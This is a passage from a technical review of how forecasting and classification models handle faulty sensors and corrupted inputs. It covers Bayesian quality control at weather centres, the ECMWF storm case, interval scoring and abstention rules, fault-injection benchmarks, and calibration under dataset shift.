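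Weather services have used this calculation for decades. *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* (Lorenc, 2009) describes the version at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. The system starts with a probability of gross error based on past experience with each kind of instrument. It updates that probability by comparing the observation with a short-range forecast, using a bell curve for good observations and a flat density for bad ones, as in the Gaussian example. It then compares neighboring observations with each other and rejects any observation whose probability of gross error exceeds 0.5.

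The cutoff of 0.5, which rejects readings beyond ±3.83, does badly in the Gaussian example. Out of 10,000 readings, 100 come from stuck sensors, and the cutoff catches 23 of them. It misses the other 77 because they are stuck at values that look normal. It also rejects about 6 healthy readings, so about one in five rejected readings is genuine.

### Faults at ordinary values

Cummings, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, says that in ocean data, wrong measurements within a reasonable range are harder to identify than obvious errors. Repeated values, a second sensor or a physical constraint can reveal these less obvious errors.

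Suppose the sensor records to the nearest 0.1 and successive healthy readings are independent. A healthy sensor then reads 2.0 about 0.7% of the time, whereas a sensor stuck there reads 2.0 every time. The fault probability r is 1.4% after one such reading, 66% after two in a row and 99.6% after three. For 0.0, which healthy sensors read more often, r passes 95% after four readings in a row. Detection takes longer if successive readings are not independent. If the quantity changes so slowly that a healthy sensor repeats its last value half the time, each repetition only doubles the odds of a fault, and it takes seven repetitions of 2.0 to bring r above one half.

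A second sensor of the same kind is usually faster. Suppose it reads −1 while the first reads 2, and each has an independent 1% chance of being stuck. The probability that the first is stuck rises to 72%, but the probability for the second also rises, to 22%, because −1 is only somewhat more typical than 2. Lorenc warns that one bad observation can make good ones nearby look suspect. The thorough solution is to compute the probability of every combination of good and bad observations, but N observations have 2^N combinations, so Lorenc considers this impracticable for more than a few.

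Physical constraints can show with near certainty that a reading is wrong, without any statistics. The dew point cannot exceed the air temperature, so if a thermometer reads 2 °C and a separate instrument reports a dew point of 6 °C, at least one of them is wrong, though finding out which one takes further evidence.

### A faulty sensor or a changed world

All of these checks rely on a difference between what healthy and faulty sensors would record, but some faults produce no such difference. In the example from Choi, the best estimate after the same shift in the readings is z/2 + 1 if the sensor is stable and z/2 if the change is a covariate shift.

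Choi shows that these are two points on a line. The model has one coefficient, a, for a change that acts through the outcome and another, b, for a change that acts through the reading. Any pair with a + 2b = 2 produces the same distribution of readings, and the best estimate is z/2 + a/2. The stable-sensor assumption sets b = 0, so a = 2, and the covariate-shift assumption sets a = 0, so b = 1. The third explanation, a newly biased sensor with an estimate of z/2 − 1, is the point a = −2.

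Bayes' rule updates the odds of two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Here that ratio is 1 for every possible set of readings, so even a million readings would leave the forecaster's probabilities for the two explanations unchanged.

The forecaster can still apply the mixture rule across explanations. If the three estimates seem equally likely, the forecast has mean z/2. Its variance is 0.5 from within each explanation plus 0.67 from disagreement between them, which gives a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 0.71 for a forecaster who assumes any one explanation. Widening is a stopgap here until the forecaster can use observed outcomes or a reference instrument to tell the explanations apart.

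### The break-even for intervals

Many systems can issue only a lower and an upper limit, not a mixture, so someone has to decide when to replace the sharp interval. The interval score gives a way to compare them. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* writes it as a loss, where lower is better. For an interval from l to u with target coverage 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below l, or
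(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above u,

and just the width, u − l, if the interval contains the outcome. At 90% coverage α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses costs as much as 20 units of width.

Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show why width and coverage both matter. They made 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability changes from step to step. An interval based on the latest value and one based only on the long-run distribution both covered about 95% of outcomes. The latest value was accurate in this simulation, so ignoring it made the interval 36% wider and raised the average loss from 9.55 to 16.09.

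In the Gaussian example, a reading of 2 gives a sharp 90% interval from 0.86 to 2.34. The base-rate interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64. The losses, averaged over the outcomes, are as follows.

| Interval | Sensor healthy | Sensor stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.84 | 20.97 |
| Base rate | 6.43 | 4.13 |

Replacing the sharp interval costs 4.58 if the sensor is healthy and saves 16.84 if it is stuck. The break-even is where the two balance, weighted by their probabilities:

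4.58 × (1 − r) = 16.84 × r, so r = 4.58 / 21.43 ≈ 0.21.

At a reading of 2, the base-rate interval is better than the sharp forecast once the fault probability exceeds 21%, well before a fault becomes more likely than not. This break-even probability varies with the reading, and is 35% at a reading of 0 and 43% at 4.5. It is low at 2 partly because the base-rate interval just includes the sharp forecast's mean of 1.6, which keeps the loss moderate if the sensor is working after all.

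The mixture gives a better interval than either alternative. At r = 0.21, its 5th and 95th percentiles are −0.73 and 2.29, and its expected loss is 3.80, compared with 5.94 for each alternative. Its upper limit is close to the sharp interval's, but its lower limit is much lower to allow for the outcomes a stuck sensor would miss. Multiplying the sharp interval's width by a constant is easier to program, but would add width above 2.34, where outcomes are rare.

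If the reading of 2 is the only evidence, r is 1.4%, and the mixture's interval is only about 3% wider than the sharp one. The forecast should therefore barely change when a sensor first sticks at an ordinary value. It should widen later, when repeated readings or the second sensor raise r.

### When to abstain

Abstaining also incurs a loss, such as the time of the person who takes over. Under the rule Chow proposed in 1970, a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question where any error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no if it is below c, and abstain in between.

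With c = 0.2, this version works badly for the river sensor. If the sensor is certainly stuck, the flood probability is the base rate of 10%, which is below 0.2, so the rule gives "no flood". Chow's rule responds to uncertainty about the outcome, which can be low for a rare event even when the instrument is useless. The problem is that this version weights both errors equally, although a missed flood is worse than a false alarm.

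Suppose instead that a missed flood costs 10, an unnecessary warning costs 1, and sending an observer to the river costs 0.5. After a low reading, the expected costs are:

| Fault probability | Flood probability | No warning | Warning | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

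A model that ignores faults always chooses no warning, and when the sensor is stuck, the loss is twice that of sending an observer. A forecaster who always uses the base rate sends an observer every time, which adds 0.38 to the loss whenever the sensor is healthy. A forecaster who uses the mixture sends one only when r exceeds 0.43. After a high reading, the same forecaster issues a warning while r is below 0.29 and otherwise sends the observer. Widening supports abstention by supplying the probability that Chow's rule needs. The comparison assumes that the observer finds out the truth. Passing the case to a person who looks at the same stuck gauge would add 0.5 to the loss and change nothing else.

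Some organizations can't assign a numerical penalty to abstention. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that two alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy. One answers as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on answered cases below a limit. The other minimizes that loss while answering at least a set share of cases. Both answer a case if its expected loss is below a threshold, refuse it if the loss is above, and choose at random if the loss is exactly at the threshold. A required share could be a bad idea for sensor networks, though, because faults come in clusters. If a communications failure takes out half the stations, a system that must answer 90% of cases has to answer many that it should refuse.

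These results assume correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A sensor fault is a severe case because it can make the model's probability wrong by almost any amount. Fixed thresholds for each class would probably not help much, because the error depends on whether the sensor is working at that moment.

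Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to inputs that may come from a different distribution. Their optimal rule abstains when a weighted sum of two terms exceeds a threshold. The first term is the chance that the most likely label is wrong, and the second is how much more probable the input is among outliers than among normal cases. The second term is the same kind of ratio that determines r. In the Gaussian example, it is 0.28 at a reading of 0 and more than 900 at 4.5. A confidence threshold omits this term, and they prove that it can then make arbitrarily bad decisions. In one of their settings, where the outliers belong to a class missing from training, the best rule abstains when the model's confidence is above a limit that varies with the input. But they apply the same penalty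 to every outlier the system accepts, even though a stuck thermometer does no harm on a night when its reading happens to be right.

### Extreme readings that are real

A warning system exists to detect extreme readings. If it treats one as a probable fault and widens the forecast, it may suppress the alarm when people need it most.

Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, studied two storms that struck Europe in December 1999. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) rejected surface pressure readings that differed from its short-range forecast by more than about 4 hPa. On December 27, during the second storm, this rule excluded most readings near the storm's center, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. As a result, ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, put the storm too far east. A manual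 check showed that every French reading was correct.

They also examined 18 months of differences between observations and forecasts. If outliers were gross errors, very large differences should be about as common as moderately large ones, but the frequency kept falling exponentially as the differences grew. They concluded that most outliers contain relevant information. One exception was a group of Chinese aircraft reports from 2007 that gave temperatures above freezing with the wrong sign. Most of the finding applies after monitoring has removed stations that are consistently wrong, so it doesn't mean that sensor faults are rare. It does suggest that modelling faults with a flat density and everything else with a bell curve will often make r too high for extreme readings.

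The result in the Gaussian example depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Suppose a storm raises the standard deviation of the outcome from 1 to 3 on 5% of days. The fault probability at a reading of 4.5 then falls from 90% to 31%, or to 2% if the forecaster knows a storm is under way. Lorenc likewise notes that real systems can reject good observations in high-impact weather if they assume the same forecast error every day.

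Neighboring sensors also help. If a second sensor reads 4 when the first reads 4.5, r falls from 90% to 3% even under the original assumptions. This works only if the sensors' faults are independent, which they were not in the ShakeAlert false alarm.

A warning can still be justified when r is large if the decision takes costs into account. With the costs above and no observer available, a warning is worthwhile whenever the flood probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. After a high reading, the mixture gives a probability between 10% and 67%, so the forecaster should issue a warning whatever the value of r. By contrast, a siren set to sound at 60% would not sound once r passed 0.12. The objection therefore applies strongly to outright rejection and to fixed probability thresholds, but much less to the mixture rule itself.

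ECMWF responded by reducing the weight of outliers without discarding them. Since 2009 it has used a distribution with a bell-shaped center and exponential tails for many kinds of observation, and has moved the rejection limit from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. In a rerun of the second storm, every station's reading kept at least 16% of its full weight, and the storm's center moved west to match the observations. The gain was smaller for the first storm. Its lowest analyzed pressure fell from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa, but a station had measured 962.4 hPa, and part of the remaining gap came from the model's coarse grid. Over three months of tests, the change had a small positive effect in the Northern Hemisphere and none in the Southern.

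Giving suspect reports a small weight instead of rejecting them also carries a risk. During development, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose hourly pressure reports were off by an almost constant 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. The old limits would have rejected these reports. Under the looser limits, a few passed with small weights, but because they all had the same error, together they pulled the analysis toward the wrong value. This brought the next forecast closer to the station's reports, so more of them passed the check. Within a few cycles the forecast had moved about 8 hPa. An automatic bias correction then removed only the remaining difference, and the analysis stayed about 9 hPa too low. Tavolato and Isaksen fixed this by letting the bias correction handle larger errors, but they noticed the problem only because they had a control analysis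 to compare against.

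## Fault-injection experiments: when models do worse than a constant prediction

The worked examples so far had one or two sensors. Most real models use more, so the working sensors could make up for a faulty one. Researchers measure how much they do through fault-injection experiments, in which they corrupt the recorded inputs but leave the outcomes unchanged.

### One faulty channel at a time

The most direct comparison with a constant prediction comes from MuViS-C, a benchmark for virtual sensors. Its nine datasets cover tasks such as estimating heart rate from a wrist device, a battery's charge and a tire's temperature. Brandt and colleagues, who built the benchmark, trained four neural networks and two models that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, on each dataset. They then corrupted one channel at a time with ten types of fault at 20 severities, from 0.05 to 1. At severity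 1, a bias fault shifts the reading by three standard deviations and a scaling fault triples it.

The most relevant measures here are the error ratio and the crossing severity. The error ratio is the root mean squared error averaged over all faults, channels and severities, divided by the error on clean data. The crossing severity is the severity at which the model's error equals the naive predictor's for the most harmful fault and channel.

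Of the 54 pairs of model and dataset, 52 had a crossing, and 15 of those came at 0.05, the mildest severity setting. At that setting, a bias is only 0.15 standard deviations, but a stuck sensor still loses all its information, because severity sets only the value at which the channel sticks. A crossing at 0.05 may therefore be due to the loss of an important sensor rather than a slight error.

Averaged over all the faults, the models still beat the naive predictor in 53 of the 54 pairs. The exception was ModernTCN, a convolutional network, whose average error on tire temperature was 38% above the naive predictor's.

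The next table gives error ratios for seven of the ten faults. The average covers the six models and three robustness-trained versions of one of them.

| Fault | Average | ModernTCN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 1.92 | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Bias | 1.81 | 2.98 | 1.55 |
| Linear drift | 1.55 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Noise | 1.55 | 2.34 | 1.26 |
| Scaling | 1.46 | 2.32 | 1.22 |
| Occasional spikes | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
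| Clipping | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

Stuck readings did the most harm, partly because of how the benchmark grades severity. A stuck channel is uninformative at every severity setting, whereas the mildest clipping, at 2.85 standard deviations, changes hardly any readings. At severity 1, both clipping limits equal the mean, so the clipped sensor behaves like one stuck at the mean.

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, with the lowest error on six of the nine datasets, but it degraded most when faults were injected. Its overall error ratio was 2.11, compared with 1.28 for XGBoost. Tree models probably degrade less because a decision tree gives the same output for every reading beyond its last split, which limits how far an extreme reading can move the prediction.

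A high ratio doesn't always make a model the worse choice. On heart rate, faults raised ModernTCN's average error from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute and XGBoost's from 9.5 to 12.4, so ModernTCN remained far better. On tire temperature the order reversed, with ModernTCN's error rising to 4.8 times its clean level and XGBoost's to 1.2 times, although that test set has only 280 cases. A low ratio can also be a sign of a weak model. The naive predictor would have a perfect ratio of 1 because it doesn't use the sensors. On data from a simulated chemical plant, most ratios were below 1.01, but the models' clean errors were already about 80% of the naive predictor's, so they had little accuracy to lose.

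### Clean accuracy as a guide to error under faults

Windmann and colleagues asked whether the model with the lowest error on clean data also performs best during a fault. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, covers air pollution in Beijing, wind turbine power, seven channels from an electricity transformer, and 862 freeway sensors. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours. The eight fault scenarios include bias, noise, spikes, stuck readings, gaps and distorted timing, and most of them affect more channels as severity rises, up to half of the channels. For each scenario, they divide the mean squared error, averaged over severities, by the clean error. The largest of the eight ratios is the worst-scenario degradation.

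The benchmark does not include a constant forecast. Its simple baselines repeat either the last reading or the previous day's readings, so they copy faulty readings too. Because the data are standardized, a constant forecast of the training mean would have a mean squared error of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. By this rough measure, a trained model did worse than a constant forecast in only one of 60 results (five models, four datasets and three training runs).

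PatchTST, a transformer network, provides the best evidence that a model can be accurate on clean data and still be fragile. Its clean error on the Beijing data was almost the same in all three runs, between 0.330 and 0.338, but its worst-scenario degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. Windmann and colleagues then examined 14 configurations from the second run whose validation losses were within 3% of each other. Four were very sensitive to spikes, with an average degradation of 2.4, while the other ten averaged 1.3. The configuration selected for its clean error was the most fragile of the 14.

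Clean error was a better guide for choosing between architectures, although the model with the lowest clean error was sometimes not the best under faults. On the wind turbine, ModernTCN had the lowest clean error, but GRU, a simple recurrent network, had the lowest error under faults. Still, in every dataset and run, the model with the lowest clean error had a worst-scenario error at most 12% above the best available. The finding that clean accuracy doesn't predict error under faults is therefore true, but choosing an architecture by clean error usually added little error. The larger danger is an occasional bad run that no clean test reveals.

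Chronos-2 is a foundation model, trained in advance on many time series and applied to new data without further training. On the Beijing and wind data, its degradation was the second lowest of the seven forecasters, but even with healthy sensors it was no better than repeating the last reading, or slightly worse. On the transformer and freeway data, it was well ahead of the simple reference when the sensors worked, but it had the highest degradation, at 1.45 and 1.91 respectively. Stuck sensors were the worst scenario on both datasets, and on the freeway data they raised its error to 1.15, probably worse than a constant prediction. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat stretch is a failure or a stable process, but they have not tested this explanation.

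Their ratios, like those from MuViS-C, can be large even when the errors are small. When the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied every model's error by at least 5.6. But the clean error was only about 0.02, and the error under faults was at most 0.16, still far below 1.

### Faults that look like a change in the world

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets and reported much larger failures. They divide faults into two levels. Observation-level faults are local events, such as a spike that arrives at the wrong time or a shock that breaks the usual relationship between channels. Mechanism-level faults are of two kinds. One gives part of the history a new trend, seasonal pattern and volatility, and deletes readings around the switch. The other makes an upstream sensor biased,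 saturated, coarsely rounded or stuck, and spreads its error to other channels after a delay.

The true future stays the same in every test, so all of these faults affect only the readings, even though the term "mechanism-level" suggests that the process itself has changed. A forecaster who believed the new trend would get a terrible score, although believing it would be right if the change were real. As in the example from Choi, the readings alone may not be enough to tell whether it is.

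Observation-level faults raised no model's error by more than 18% in the median test, so the ranking of models barely changed. The rank correlations between clean and faulty error were 0.93 and 0.95. Under mechanism-level faults, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.06. These faults also produced all 884 cases in which a model's error grew at least tenfold.

Both forecasting benchmarks include the transformer data and a 96-hour forecast, so their error ratios can be compared. SensorFault-Bench gives the ratio for the worst of its eight scenarios, while TS-Fault gives an average over all its faults.

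| Model | SensorFault-Bench | TS-Fault |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 1.25 | 150 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.29 | 231 |
| PatchTST | 1.31 | 190 |
| Chronos-2 (left), Chronos (right) | 1.45 | 371 |

The benchmarks put the models in nearly the same order, but their ratios differ by a factor of more than 100 for every model except GRU. The size of the injected faults probably explains most of this difference. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a forecast that repeats the last reading has a mean squared error of 1.2 on clean data and 130 under faults, so its typical error rises from about 1.1 to 11. This forecast only copies a reading, so the faults must have moved the readings very far. In SensorFault-Bench, the bias never exceeds 0.75 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues also place each fault in the part of the history that matters most to the forecast, so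 their results are closer to a worst case.

Even these faults barely affected GRU and a similar network, LSTM. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way such networks smooth their inputs over time. A simpler explanation may be that both keep their internal signals between −1 and 1, which limits how far an extreme reading can move the forecast. This would fit the theory about ReLU networks, whose scores have no such limit.

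Some of the broader conclusions in *TS-Fault* are too strong. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.54 between the models' ranks for clean accuracy and for robustness, and they warn that choosing a model by clean accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. But they rank robustness by the increase in error divided by the clean error, so accurate models tend to rank low partly because their increase is divided by a smaller number. N-BEATS, the most accurate of the 21 models on clean data, had the fourth-lowest error under faults. They also call foundation models the most fragile, which matches SensorFault-Bench on the transformer and freeway data but not on the other two datasets.

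Ordinary sensor faults can have large effects, even though the results for observation-level faults were mild. *TS-Fault* classes stuck and biased sensors as mechanism-level faults, and in MuViS-C a single stuck or biased channel raised the average error by 80 to 90%, although the fault did not spread to any other channel.

### What robust training gains and costs

Robust training prepares a model for bad inputs. *TS-Fault* doesn't test it, but the other two benchmarks do. Brandt and colleagues applied three methods to one of their networks, a transformer. Adversarial training adds small input changes chosen to increase the error as much as possible. Input dropout blanks out random channels. Fault pretraining first teaches the network to reconstruct corrupted channels. The percentages below are calculated from their averages across the nine datasets and compare each model with the same transformer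 after ordinary training.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | – | – | 1.72 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | +33% | −3% | 1.25 |
| Transformer, input dropout | +27% | +10% | 1.48 |
| Transformer, fault pretraining | +20% | −11% | 1.27 |
| XGBoost, ordinary training | +9% | −19% | 1.28 |

Adversarial training gave the best error ratio of any model in the benchmark, but almost entirely because it raised the clean error. Input dropout increased the error both with and without faults, though it works much better when a detector finds the faulty channel and replaces its readings with their mean. Fault pretraining reduced the error under faults but more than doubled the clean error on heart rate. XGBoost had lower errors than all three, with and without faults, and needed no special training.

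In SensorFault-Bench, adversarial training had a much smaller effect on clean error, changing the average by no more than 0.02 on any dataset. It reduced the worst-scenario error by about 9% on the Beijing data and 6% on the wind data. The difference probably comes from tuning. Windmann and colleagues chose all training settings by clean error alone, whereas Brandt and colleagues also rewarded robustness, because they expected tuning on clean error to select perturbations too weak to make a difference. The benchmarks may therefore show the same trade-off between clean error and robustness, with cautious settings in one and aggressive settings in the other.

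Training on one set of faults gave unreliable protection against others. When Windmann and colleagues trained models on fault types absent from the test, degradation fell on the freeway data in all three runs, but on the Beijing and wind data it fell in some runs and rose in others. RevIN, a common normalization method, rescales each channel by its mean and spread over the recent past, and a lasting fault distorts both. It reduced clean error on the transformer and freeway data but raised the average worst-scenario error on every dataset in every run. Averaging several networks was the safest option. It lowered clean error in all 12 combinations of dataset and run and worst-scenario error in 11, but the gains were small and the extra networks take more computation.

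A model can be made robust to failed sensors without losing accuracy if it knows which ones have failed. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) examines road networks in which half the traffic detectors stop reporting. On one network, a model that combines all the detectors normally had an error 43% lower than a model that treats each detector separately. After the failures its error was 7% higher, even though the test counted only forecasts for detectors that still worked. A version trained to fill in the missing detectors' internal representations kept a 42% advantage and lost no accuracy on complete data. But it relies on a list of failed detectors from the monitoring system, and that list would not include a sensor that is stuck or biased without anyone's knowledge.

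### Limits of the evidence

All three benchmarks generate faults from formulas, and most of the faults occur alone. MuViS-C corrupts one channel at a time, while SensorFault-Bench can corrupt many, but with only one type of fault. Neither design would cover the ShakeAlert false alarm, which combined a communications failure with a faulty seismometer. Both also inject faults regardless of what is happening in the data, so they don't test what happens when floods or earthquakes disable the sensors that measure them.

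None of the benchmarks estimates how often each fault occurs. MuViS-C gives every fault type and severity equal weight, so the drift results matter far more than the overall average to an operator whose sensors mostly drift slowly. Windmann and colleagues say they chose their severity limits to make datasets comparable, not to match rates in the field. They say operators should check the results against recorded faults from their own systems.

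All three benchmarks score only point forecasts, so they don't show how certain the models claimed to be. At an error ratio of 1.92, the average for stuck channels in MuViS-C, a model's 90% intervals would cover only about 61% of outcomes. This assumes that the intervals keep a fixed width based on the model's clean errors, and that the errors stay normally distributed with mean zero. Only experiments that record stated confidence under corruption can show whether models widen their intervals enough to prevent this loss of coverage.

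## Experiments on stated confidence under corrupted inputs

To test whether a classifier becomes less confident as its inputs get worse, researchers corrupt the test cases in steps and compare confidence with accuracy at each step. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 16 types of corruption, including noise and blur, at five intensities to the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The correct labels stayed the same, as the outcomes do in a fault-injection experiment.

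The main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.2. The next table gives the median error across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

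| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Dropout | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Calibration got worse for every method as corruption got stronger, but it worsened least for ensembles. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated, so the advantage of ensembles probably doesn't come from their size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages many predictions, came second. Temperature scaling helped a lot on mild corruptions but much less on strong ones, because its constant is fitted to clean data.

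Log loss can show whether a model does worse than forecasting the base rate, which calibration error can't do because the base-rate forecast is itself calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a forecast that gives every class 10% has a log loss of 2.30. Across the corrupted versions, the ordinary network's upper quartile was 2.36 (the appendix prints the quartile labels for this score in reverse), so it did worse than that constant forecast on about a quarter of them. The ensemble's upper quartile was 1.54.

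The experiment most like a table of sensor readings used advertising data. The model predicts whether someone will click on an ad from 13 numbers and 26 categories, and Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories at random with increasing probability. About 25% of cases were positive, so always forecasting that base rate would give a log loss of about 0.56. The ordinary network did worse than that on at least three quarters of the corrupted versions, with a median log loss of 0.79. Temperature scaling raised the median to 0.83, while the ensemble's median of 0.55 was about as good as the base rate. Most of the rise in the Brier score came from poorer calibration rather than lost information, so someone who knew how corrupt the data were could have undone much of the damage by making the probabilities less extreme.

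Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a network with a distribution over its weights did better, although it was the least accurate on clean digits. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the categories were random.

The success of ensembles on images probably doesn't carry over to a sensor stuck at an ordinary value. A blurred or noisy photograph looks unlike the training data, so the networks in the ensemble are more likely to make different predictions.

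### Changes of instrument

Artificial noise and blur may be a poor guide to the effects of a new hospital scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used data with naturally occurring differences. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, using images that included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining and wildlife photographs from different places. Some shifts combine a new scanner with new patients and a different rate of disease, so only part of the evidence isolates the effect of the instrument.

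The study confirms the main result about ensembles, which were better calibrated than their members on both ordinary and shifted data, whichever calibration method the researchers used. Classifiers built on image foundation models were also consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. Based on a separate test, the researchers attributed this to the foundation models' earlier training and not to their size.

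The study's results are more favorable to temperature scaling than those of Ovadia and colleagues. For single models, the method held up much better when the data used to fit the constant included some texture photographs unrelated to the task. A set of photographs about a tenth the size of the ordinary calibration data was usually enough, and the photographs helped even on medical tasks. This simple change worked at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

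Adding the textures often had drawbacks, though. Temperature scaling applies one constant to every case, so a constant that reduces overconfidence on shifted images also lowers confidence on clean ones, where confidence may already have been accurate. For ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration on both clean and shifted images, perhaps because averaging several networks already lowers confidence and the extra correction went too far. Ensembles did best when each member was calibrated on ordinary data before averaging.

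Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the constant for each image, using the distance between the image's internal representation and those of nearby training images. This helped substantially on the mammograms, where only the scanner changed. It helped little on many of the other datasets, and with some calibration methods it made results worse on the tissue samples. This distance can be used to detect a new scanner only if the scanner shifts the representations into regions with few training images.

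### When a predictor is measured differently in use

Clinical models offer a cleaner test of bias, scaling and noise because they often have only a few numeric inputs. A model may rely on body weight from a scale, for example, while the doctors who use it ask patients what they weigh. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe such differences with one equation:

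x′ = ψ + θx + ε.

Here ψ is a bias, θ is a scaling factor, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Using a glucose monitor from another manufacturer might change ψ. Using self-reported weight might change θ, since heavier people tend to understate their weight by more.

The study's main result is that measurement error alone does not cause miscalibration. A logistic regression fitted to noisy readings has a smaller coefficient, gives less extreme probabilities, and stays calibrated as long as the noise remains the same. It becomes miscalibrated when new readings differ in quality from those in the training data.

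The calibration slope measures how overconfident the forecasts are. It is the coefficient b when one fits the actual log odds as a + b × (forecast log odds). A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too cautious. If a is 0 and b is 0.38, events forecast at 90% happen only about 70% of the time.

For a single predictor that is roughly normal within each outcome group, a short calculation gives

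b = θ(s² + σ₀²) / (θ²s² + σ₁²),

where s² is the variance of the true value within a group, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise when the model was fitted and σ₁ is its value in use. More noise in use makes the denominator larger and the slope smaller. If a units error multiplies the whole reading by θ, noise included, then σ₁ = θσ₀ and the slope is simply 1/θ. A bias doesn't appear in the formula because it moves every forecast's log odds by the same amount. It makes all the risks too high or too low without making them more extreme.

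Luijken and colleagues checked the effects by simulation in 432 scenarios, each with 2,000 patients for fitting and 2,000 for testing, and repeated each test 10,000 times. About half the patients had the outcome, so a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.250. The table gives some results for a single predictor whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. Each row is an average over several noise levels. With s² = 0.74, the formula above gives nearly the same slopes.

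| Readings in use | Calibration slope | Brier score with the original readings | Brier score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| Same noise, bias of 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.219 |
| More noise | 0.38 | 0.204 | 0.257 |
| More noise, θ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| More noise, θ = 2 | 0.43 | 0.204 | 0.232 |
| Less noise | 3.11 | 0.230 | 0.220 |

With noisier readings, the model's Brier score rises from 0.204 to 0.257, slightly worse than that of a constant forecast. The noisy readings are still useful, since a model fitted to readings of the same quality scores 0.230. About half of the rise therefore comes from lost information, and the other half from using the old coefficient on worse data. A wider forecast would have kept the model ahead of the constant one.

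The last row shows the opposite problem: a better instrument improves the Brier score but makes the forecasts far too cautious. The slope is 3.1, so events forecast at 60% happen about 78% of the time. An operator who replaces a poor sensor with a good one should therefore recalibrate the model too.

Doubling θ looks almost beneficial in the table because it doubles the true value but not the noise, which makes the signal easier to see. A units error would not do this. The small effect of bias also reflects the size of the bias tested, only a quarter of a standard deviation, which made forecasts near 50% at most about five percentage points too high.

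In another test, readings were noisier only for patients who had the outcome, like those from a river gauge that becomes unreliable during floods. The slope fell to 0.55 and the Brier score rose from 0.217 to 0.237. In models with two predictors, performance fell less when one predictor kept its original quality.

Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, extended the work to models that predict whether an event will occur by a given time. They simulated a million patients per dataset and measured skill by comparing the model's Brier score with that of a forecast based only on how common the outcome was. Skill was 0.17 with unchanged readings and ranged from 0.17 down to −0.17 across combinations of bias, scaling and noise, so in the worst case the model did worse than the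 base rate. Random noise did the most to reduce the model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients, while bias mainly affected the average risk.

They propose estimating the damage before a model goes into use. The user identifies a predictor that practitioners will measure differently, looks up plausible values of ψ, θ and σ in the literature, and simulates the effect on the model. They illustrate this with a diabetes model and self-reported body mass index. The example also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of measurement in real data. Before they simulated any change in the index, the model already predicted about twice as many diabetes cases as occurred in the validation data, where the disease was less common than in the original study.

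### Radiation detectors and satellite images

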